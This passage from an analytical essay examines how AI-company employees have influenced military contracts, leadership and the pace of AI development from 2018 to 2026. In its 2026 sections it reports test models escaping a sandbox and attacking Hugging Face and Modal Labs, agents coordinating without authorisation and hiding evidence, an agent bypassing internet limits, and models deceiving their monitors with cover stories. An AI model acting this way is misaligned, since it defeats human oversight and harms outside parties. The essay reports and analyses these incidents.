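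Investors also pressed the board. Microsoft's chief executive backed Altman, while other investors tried to arrange his return and considered suing the directors. Shontell had heard that a venture capital firm helped to draft the staff letter. The investors might have got Altman back by themselves, but they had unusually little power over the board. OpenAI's directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company, so shareholders could not vote them out. A lawsuit could have taken months, whereas mass resignation could have emptied the company in a week. Pressure from staff was therefore probably the main reason Altman returned, although their threat to resign would have been much less credible without Microsoft's offer.

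### Loyalty, mission or money

Employees had at least three reasons to sign. Many were presumably loyal to Altman. They also invoked the company's mission, writing that the directors had "undermined our mission and company" by the way they dismissed him. And they had a lot of money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had offered to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the start of December, nobody had been paid yet, and Shontell thought the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman returned.

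All three motives favoured signing, so the number of signatures can't show which mattered most, but the order in which employees signed might. If money was the main motive, employees with many shares to sell should have signed before recent recruits with none. If loyalty was the main motive, the people who had worked most closely with Altman should have signed first, however many shares they owned.

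Employees who carried out the threat and moved to Microsoft would have given up the share sale, which is some evidence that they weren't thinking only of money. But they wouldn't have to leave if the threat succeeded, and making it was also the best available way to save the sale. Money may not have been the strongest motive for most people, but it probably helps explain why almost nobody refused. Petitions at Google against military work offered signatories no financial gain, and only a small minority of employees signed.

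The staff revolt at OpenAI gives some reason to doubt that employees will restrain their chief executive. OpenAI's board had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity, ahead of any duty to investors, and the staff overrode its decision to dismiss Sam Altman by threatening to resign. They may have been right to do so, since the directors had not explained what Altman had done wrong. Still, the industry's largest display of staff power made it harder for a board to dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support.

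### Project Maven

The best-known staff victory over a military contract came five years earlier. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones, partly to help identify targets. Google's role in it became public in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it. Google's leaders resisted at first, and several employees resigned (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

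In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion.

Belfield suggests that management and the government saw the contract as a matter between the two of them, and were not prepared for employees to act as a third party whose agreement they needed. Other explanations for the reversal are weak. Google's leaders had defended the contract, so they did not already agree with the protesters. The customer wanted to continue, no accident had occurred, and the company gave up revenue by leaving. Bad publicity probably contributed, but employees generated much of it. Maven is therefore good evidence that staff can change what a developer does, even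 when the signatories are a small share of the company.

The victory had less effect on the Pentagon's actions. The Pentagon carried on with other suppliers, and Palantir's Maven Smart System now uses AI to help military personnel identify potential targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

Google's pledge lasted until February 2025, when the company removed the language about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, which gave global competition for AI leadership as the reason, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

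In the essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026), a former research scientist there, reports that Hassabis later told staff the principles had not changed. Google's test had become whether the benefits of a use substantially outweighed its harms. Turner objects that a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. A rule that lets managers weigh each contract as it arrives would have been a much weaker concession to the protesters of 2018.

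In 2018 Google staff were also fighting Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Two of them wrote that employees organising against one project after another, which they called "ethics whack-a-mole", could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions.

### OpenAI's Pentagon deal

By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic challenged in court. Hours after the refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

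OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, which gave its employees clear grounds to object to OpenAI's deal. Nolan reported dissent inside the company, at least one senior resignation and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Altman apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

Staff pressure wasn't the only reason Altman acted. OpenAI was losing customers while Anthropic's app climbed to the top of Apple's download chart, which would have given him a commercial reason to act even if every employee had approved of the deal. The protesters and customers didn't stop the contract, but they may have changed some of its terms.

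Legal experts who compared the published wording told Nolan that OpenAI's contract appeared to offer some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, while Google's later contract did not. OpenAI faced much more criticism than Google, inside and outside the company. Protest may have improved OpenAI's terms, but its leaders had endorsed similar limits before any protest began and might have asked for the wording anyway. OpenAI has also published only a small part of its contract, and the rest could undermine the guarantee.

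### The campaign inside Google

Turner's essay gives an unusually detailed account of one employee trying to build leverage. He began in January 2026, after federal immigration officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He soon broadened his campaign to try to stop Google from signing an unrestricted contract with the Pentagon.

He decided against a mass protest. Google had already ignored a large petition about immigration enforcement, and he thought it wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit. But a few researchers who were very hard to replace might be enough, or possibly just one. In terms of the formula, he sought the largest possible L instead of a larger n.

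He chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of its Gemini models, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and several senior employees signalled that they would take a stand if he did. In Granovetter's terms, these senior employees had a threshold of 1, meaning they would act once one other person had. The plan therefore depended on Dean having a threshold of 0, meaning he would act without waiting for anyone else.

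Dean and other researchers from Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the involvement of Google employees added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. Those officials remembered that Google had dropped Maven and worried that it might back out again. So the 2018 protest was still affecting Google's military business eight years later, and the brief may have delayed the new deal.

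Turner saw no sign, though, that Dean had threatened to resign. Dean may have argued against the contract in private.

Turner also made a more modest request. He wrote a 25-page proposal that would have let Google supply the military with AI for purposes such as missile defence, while ruling out autonomous targeting without human control and the mass profiling of people. A review body would have advised on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any time management overrode it. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their team said the evaluation would take months, and Google signed the military deal before it was finished. Senior managers had meanwhile assured Turner that Google would never agree to such a deal.

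On 27 April, more than 600 Google employees sent an open letter to Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive. Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* (2026) reported that the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. They asked him to refuse all classified work because the company could neither see nor stop harmful uses on a classified network, according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. News that Google had signed an agreement came out within about a day, so the letter was probably too late to affect the decision. The letter had about 1,000 signatures by early May.

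The contract permits "any lawful government purpose". It states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, experts told Nolan that this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon. One legal researcher she interviewed said Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses the government wants.

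The resignations came afterwards, one or two at a time. Turner left in June. That month, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had quit over the military contracts. Dean had left by August, though nothing public connects his departure to the deal. In October, two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

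Liguori resembles the lone rioter whom no one else in the crowd joined. She stopped working the day after the deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) called this a "personal sick-out". She told the BBC that colleagues were afraid to speak because they might face retaliation. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation. If the people who left between June and October had jointly threatened to leave in March, Google would have had to weigh losing all of them before it signed. Because they left separately, the company could replace them one at a time, with the contract already in force.

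### The four cases compared

| Case | Demand | Share signing | Outside option | Cost of conceding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Drop one Pentagon contract | About 3,000 people, a small minority | Similar jobs at other technology firms | The contract, and later a $10 billion bid | Google did not renew |
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Reinstate Altman and replace the board | 97% | Jobs for everyone at Microsoft | Little money, but the directors' seats | Altman returned |
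| OpenAI and the Pentagon, 2026 | Objections to the deal and its terms | Unclear | Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms | Changes to part of a contract | Apology and promise to renegotiate |
| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | Refuse all classified work | Over 600 people, later about 1,000, a small minority | Anthropic | Pentagon business and the risk of retaliation | Google signed |

The share of staff who signed doesn't explain the results on its own, since Maven's opponents won with the signatures of a small minority. The 2026 Google letter had even less support. Engadget's *DeepMind workers urge Google to drop military contracts* reports that about 200 DeepMind employees, or 5% of its staff, signed a letter in 2024, which implies a workforce of about 4,000. Even if DeepMind was still that size in 2026 and all 1,000 signatories worked there, three-quarters of its employees did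 not sign.

The cost of conceding (C) explains more. Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work* reports that the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI developers in 2025. Google could easily do without that revenue. But the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had just shown that it might punish a company for refusing, and Google had other government contracts and antitrust cases to consider. The risk of retaliation was probably a much larger part of C than the lost revenue.

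Turner's proposal asked for far less than the open letter, but he still couldn't get the people responsible to evaluate it in time.

### Has staff leverage eroded?

Current and former Google employees told Nolan that it has. One of them, who had resigned over Maven, pointed to layoffs and to employers' hope that AI can replace engineers. She also said that after 2018 Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find others who agreed with them. In the threshold model, people can't respond to protesters they don't know about. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues hadn't heard of the 2026 letter, or even of the deal.

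Google has also become more willing to punish or ignore employees who protest. In 2024 it fired dozens who had protested against Project Nimbus, its contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Signatories of that year's DeepMind letter, which called for the company to deny military users access to its AI, said they had received no meaningful response.

Competition has also left staff who object to military work with fewer alternative employers. In 2018 an engineer who objected to military AI could find similar work at many companies that did none. Nolan reported that by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to terms like Google's. Anthropic had refused them, but it is still a poor alternative for someone who opposes all military work, because the armed forces had used its models to sort data and identify potential targets. Pay for the best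 researchers is as good as ever, but the threat to leave for an employer with fewer military ties has become less convincing.

These are good reasons to think that employees have less leverage over Google's military contracts than in 2018, but they don't show a general decline. The OpenAI revolt came five years after Maven and was far more powerful, and OpenAI's staff got at least a promise of better terms in 2026. Employees are also still organising, as a July 2026 letter on the pace of AI development shows. Four cases involving two companies and very different demands can't establish a trend across the industry.

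It is also unclear whether star researchers have lost leverage, because none of them is known to have threatened to leave Google before it signed. Their pay suggests that losing them would still hurt the company badly. Google also still refuses some work. Turner notes that it stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and he took this as a sign that its review process can block at least the most obvious weapons projects.

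Belfield's idea that AI staff are a veto player on military work has held up badly, since Google went ahead with its contract without their agreement. Employees can still delay a contract, make it more embarrassing or narrow it slightly, but they couldn't prevent this one.

### Should unelected employees decide defence policy?

If the Google letter had succeeded, a few hundred engineers, some of whom aren't American and don't live in the United States (Liguori is an Italian who lives in London), would have denied the US military a tool that its elected government wanted and the law allowed. Pentagon leaders argue that they need to be free to use commercial AI for any lawful purpose. On this view, voters, Congress and the courts should set the limits, because they can be held to account and a company's employees can't. Staff could also use the same leverage for causes that the protesters would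 hate, such as blocking help for a democracy under attack or pushing their employer into military work that the public opposes.

Hassabis has made a related argument, that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Anyone who agrees will think a staff veto over military work helps authoritarian states, whose engineers have no such veto.

The protesters' best reply is that declining to supply something isn't the same as making policy. A government can decide what its army may do without being entitled to any particular person's labour, and it can buy from someone else. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, covered by agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). The executives who accepted the contract were also unelected.

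"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds. Legal experts told Nolan that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice would amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Lawmakers wrote the relevant statutes before such analysis was possible. Elections are a poor check on classified work because voters, like Google's staff, can't see the results. A defender of the Pentagon could argue that the remedy is to change the law. Turner would like that too, and thinks Google should have lobbied Congress for safeguards even if it felt forced to sign.

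The claim that refusing isn't making policy becomes less convincing as the refusal becomes more effective. Staff at one company who refuse while seven other companies supply the Pentagon haven't overruled the government. But if the staff of every capable developer refused, they would be deciding what the armed forces could have. The protesters of 2026 were far from having that power.

The objection is also stronger against some demands than others. The open letter asked Google to refuse all classified work, which would have ruled out uses that few people oppose, such as missile defence. Turner's proposal would have allowed those uses and excluded only a short list of others, with the reasons written down where employees could dispute them. A government that dislikes such terms can reject them and look for another supplier, as the US government did with Anthropic. But it also labelled the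 company a security risk, which is hard to defend as a democratic government simply choosing what to buy.

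## Staff calls to slow AI development in 2026

Employees who want AI development to slow down are asking for much more than employees who oppose a military contract. Google could have refused the Pentagon and kept selling the same models to everyone else, whereas a developer that slows its research may fall behind on every product it sells. If competition determines what developers do, staff should have the least influence over the pace of development. The events of 2026 are a good test of that argument, because by September the leaders of several companies had publicly agreed with worried employees that development was going too fast.

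### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before the year's main events, Anthropic had already weakened a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In late February 2026, the company narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might pose a catastrophic risk, Axios reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

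This is strong evidence for the competition argument. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted a more careful company, and they control the important votes. If the values of leaders and staff could sustain a promise to stop unilaterally at any company, they should have done so at Anthropic.

But the change doesn't prove that competition overrode those values. Someone who cares only about safety might also oppose a pause that lets a more careless rival take the lead. Competition could have changed what Anthropic's leaders thought was safe, as well as what they thought was commercially viable.

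### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws, having made both less likely to refuse. The models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and reach the internet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They then identified Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, as a possible source of the answers to the test.

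The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reported that the models attacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs over four days before being caught and shut down. OpenAI's agents also communicated with each other without authorisation that summer and tried to hide the evidence, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

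OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that companies were building AI too fast, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The attack gave them a concrete example of a danger they had previously had to argue about in theory. It also gave OpenAI's executives a reason to slow down regardless of what their staff thought, so it is hard to isolate the effect of staff pressure after July.

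### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July, a week after the disclosure, employees of several developers published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

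The letter's only request was for the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down or stop training models. Fortune (2026) described the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary".

The letter did not specify the tools either. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given place create AI above a specified level of capability. Under that definition, a government would at least need ways to measure capability and to find out whether developers were complying.

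Because the request was modest, people with very different opinions could sign it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted companies to coordinate to slow down the race, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. The number of signatures therefore measures how many employees wanted to prepare for a slowdown, and far fewer may have wanted one immediately.

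### How many employees signed

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

| Company | Employees according to LinkedIn | Signatories | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
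| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
| Total | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's employee totals come from users' own profiles, so they can include people who have left and miss employees without a profile. They also cover recruiters and salespeople, whose departure would worry a developer much less than losing its best researchers. Trask counted signatures by searching for company names on the letter's website, which could introduce small errors.

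The Google row also overstates DeepMind's share, because it compares all Google signatories with DeepMind's headcount. Signatories gave their employer as Google, and at least one worked for Google Cloud, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted on GitHub. The headcount may also be too high, which would have the opposite effect. The 2024 letter against military work implied that DeepMind had about 4,000 employees. If that were still right and every Google signatory worked there, the share would be 5%.

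Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed, later guessed that 1,386 signatories made up about 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Her estimate implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, far below LinkedIn's figure for just three companies. On either estimate, the signatories were a small minority, but an unusual number of them were senior.

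Of the 1,134 signatories on akrolsmir's list, 267 (nearly a quarter) were anonymous, even though the letter did not ask their employers to do anything. Some may have disliked publicity, but others were probably afraid of how colleagues or managers would react.

### A letter that executives signed

The letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other Anthropic co-founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter.

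Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly two months before the letter, so the company would probably have supported the idea without any signatures from ordinary employees. The letter was therefore very different from the petitions at Google, whose signatories were trying to change their leaders' minds.

Staff may have made more difference at OpenAI. Altman had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, but one commentator quoted by Mowshowitz credited Wang and two other safety researchers with a central role in the letter. OpenAI fired all three about two months later, for reasons the three dispute. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "castrated" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих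 ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of Axios reporting. The source may have exaggerated to embarrass the company, but evidently thought that researchers had affected its policy.

OpenAI's endorsement required little of the company because the tools it supported did not exist, the time for using them was unspecified, and the government that would use them had not agreed to build them.

### Why OpenAI paused in August

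OpenAI's decisions to pause training are more informative, because a pause delays products that the company wants to sell. Within two days of the letter's publication, Axios reported that Altman had said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The letter is very unlikely to have caused a pause that Altman had already described by then, although employees could have argued for one privately.

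In early August OpenAI also suspended parts of its work on its next model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack capabilities in its safety framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August.

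The security findings explain the timing of these decisions much better than the letter does, and they also explain why OpenAI paused only parts of its work. Government pressure may have contributed, since the Trump administration had begun acting as the industry's gatekeeper after Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit hidden software flaws. A developer about to release a model with similar abilities could expect officials to take an interest.

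Anthropic's response also suggests that the letter wasn't the cause. Its employees were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign, so if staff opinion produced pauses, Anthropic should have paused first. Instead, it said on 14 August that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it had no plans to release the stronger system and described this as ordinary research practice.

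In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had already disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations. Two companies with very different levels of staff support for the letter both cut back after their own incidents, as we'd expect if the incidents were the main cause.

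Employees still influenced the Astra decision indirectly. Most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when the dangers it described were largely theoretical. The people who wrote its cyber threshold that year gave colleagues in 2026 an agreed reason to stop. Without that threshold, someone worried about Astra would have had to persuade managers that its abilities were dangerous enough to justify a delay.

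The delay was short. On 3 September OpenAI announced the release of Astra, initially limiting Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era" moments after the company admitted that it was finding its systems increasingly hard to control or even monitor, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026).

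OpenAI paused again later that month. On 20 September an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions, and by 25 September the company had stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The incident explains the timing of the pause, but public staff pressure was much stronger by then than in July, so it may have affected how much OpenAI stopped.

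### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, resigned publicly on 8 September. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He told the New York Times that the Hugging Face attack had added to his concern, but that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing and eventually it kind of snapped".

Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears after Anthropic whistleblower* pointed out that Coxon released no internal documents and accused nobody of specific misconduct. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he criticized both. His objection was structural in that sense. If the danger comes from companies racing each other, neither replacing a reckless manager with a conscientious one nor moving from OpenAI to Anthropic will remove it.

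His resignation had an unusually large effect on colleagues. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Evan Hubinger, who led research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch, then at Google DeepMind, wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone.

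This looks like Granovetter's threshold model, where one person's action lowers the risk for the next. All three had already signed the July letter, so Coxon probably made an existing concern easier to express. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, said fear of seeming alarmist had kept researchers quiet.

Six people told the New York Times that AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards. The July letter had asked only for preparation. On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wanted to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. A group that spans several companies could avoid one weakness of the Google campaign, in which people resigned separately after the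 decision. So far the coalition is a way to organise employees, and no known company decision can be credited to it.

### Did Coxon prompt Amodei's essay?

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers had to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed.

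The order of events suggests that Coxon prompted the essay, but Amodei already held much of this position. His company had called for a pause mechanism in June, he had signed the letter in July, and the summer's attacks had strengthened the case. Coxon and the colleagues who supported him probably affected when Amodei published and how urgently he wrote, but are less likely to have changed his basic opinion.

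Altman's response may owe more to staff, some of whom were openly asking for a pause. At a meeting with employees that same week, he said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival developers, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were recognised safety standards. But he had also talked about pacing development in July, and a promise to slow down alongside rivals doesn't commit a company to anything until the rivals agree.

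The essay led to one checkable change. Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic later agreed to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, "employee-like access" to its offices and internal systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The agreement excluded its model designs. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what it could publish.

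Giving evaluators access may make dangerous decisions harder to hide, but it doesn't slow development by itself. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes Amodei as having written that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". So although employees who wanted a pause agreed with him about the danger, they didn't get what they asked for.

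### Why agreement did not produce a slowdown

Both companies continued to develop more powerful systems after September, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). In July, Axios had compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated.

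The table shows how a company might value each outcome in such a game. Higher numbers are better for the company choosing.

| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

If the rival slows, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by slowing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing. So the company continues in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3 if both had slowed.

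But leaders who really fear a catastrophe would not value winning the race so highly. Suppose they value continuing alone at 2 instead of 4. Their best choice is then to match their rival, whether it slows or continues. Economists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if sufficiently assured that the other will too.

Let q be the probability that the rival slows. Slowing is worth 3q on average, and continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so the company should slow if q is more than one half. If it has five rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by continuing, each must be at least 87% likely to slow for there to be an even chance that all five do.

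These numbers are invented, but they show how staff values could matter a lot without changing the result. Conscientious employees and leaders can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but they can't make their rivals trustworthy. Altman's offer to slow down alongside other developers fits an assurance game, though a company in a prisoner's dilemma might make the same offer to look responsible.

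The July letter dealt with this problem better than a petition at a single company could. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. When employees of several companies sign the same letter, each company gets some evidence about the others. Tools for checking whether a rival has slowed down would provide much more evidence.

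The companies faced several obstacles to coordinating. Two people told the New York Times that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed to pause. A government could remove that risk by supervising the agreement, but President Trump called the alarm over AI a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously absent from the July signatories' employers, although Musk supported pacing in September.

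Competition with China may be less of an obstacle to slowing down than it seems. Lifland and colleagues argued that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. This would reduce the disadvantage of slowing first but not remove it, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

The companies also competed for investors. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to list their shares and had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company that slows down before a listing may raise less money, which makes it harder to pay for computing later. Anthropic included "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its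 prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*, and went ahead with the listing.

OpenAI slowed down alone at least twice in 2026, including in August, when its main rival was saying that it didn't need to pause its own best models. This refutes the simplest version of the competition argument, that no developer can ever slow down alone. But the pauses followed specific incidents or test results, and the August one lasted only weeks. The evidence fits a weaker version well, that competition allows short pauses a company can justify by a particular failure, but not a long slowdown in response to a general danger.

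Even this case doesn't clearly show how much staff values shape company conduct, because staff and leaders agreed on less than their statements suggested. Amodei never endorsed a halt to training, and most employees signed nothing. The companies kept developing AI, but they may have moved slightly slower than they would have without the warnings, and nobody outside the companies can tell whether they did.

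### The November dispute over unreleased models

By November the disagreement had shifted to unreleased models. In an essay on 22 November, Pachocki called for industry-wide limits. He wanted progress beyond them to depend on whether developers understood how their models behaved. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Two days later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed they could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

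Employees disagreed over whether training should stop. They also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Two dozen anonymous sources are enough to show that the dispute exists, but not how many of the companies' thousands of employees are on each side.

The executives' public position was closer to their critics' than this suggests. Pachocki had just proposed limits, and Amodei had called for a slower pace. The executives and their critics disagreed mainly about what a company should do before its rivals accept the same limits. The executives wanted to keep working towards an agreement while improving safeguards, but the most worried employees thought their company should stop training even if nobody else did.

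One compromise under discussion was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse, but it might not slow development much, because companies can use unreleased models to speed up their own research. Anthropic already used its unreleased Model 2 "heavily" for coding and generating data. Keeping models internal would also not address some employees' fear that a model might escape from inside the company, as an OpenAI model had during a test in July.

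Anthropic made a similar point in its reply to Mills. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson said, adding that the company might slow down or hold back even when it was costly, and that it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow more time for security. After Anthropic's stock market debut, Amodei had also promised not to speed up training until the company was confident in its safety, and not to yield to business or political pressure. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

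The delay to pre-training is the most useful part of these replies because it is an action rather than a promise. It could reflect pressure from the staff who had been asking for more caution since July, but it could equally reflect what the company learned from the summer's break-ins, or a wish to protect a valuable model from thieves. Anthropic has not disclosed who proposed the delay or how long the schedule slipped, and both facts would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

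## Taking concerns outside the company

In November 2026, employees took their concerns to a journalist by telling Axios about their companies' unreleased models. They could also have gone to a regulator or legislator, or made a public statement under their own names. Each route reaches people the companies' managers can't overrule, but what those people can do varies a lot.

| Route | What the recipient can do | What the recipient needs | Main weakness |
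|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Demand documents, fine the company or order a change | Signs that the company broke a law the regulator enforces | Slow, and the employee may never learn the result |
| Legislator | Question executives in public and propose laws | A problem that a committee can explain to voters | Can rarely stop a particular project |
| Journalist | Publish the facts and find more sources | Documents, or several people whose accounts agree | Can't force the company to answer |
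| Public statement | Alert colleagues, customers and officials | A reason to trust the person speaking | Readers may have only one person's word |

A disclosure is likely to work if outsiders can check the evidence, it reaches someone with power over the company, and the employee can withstand the consequences. In September 2025, for example, more than 30 current and former workers at xAI described users asking Grok for child sexual abuse material, which it sometimes produced. According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, xAI made no reports in 2024 to the US centre that collects such cases, while other companies made 67,000 related to AI. Investigators could check that figure, and the police and regulators had clear powers to act. An employee who thinks her company is building superhuman AI too quickly has no evidence that outsiders could check as easily.

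### OpenAI's exit agreements

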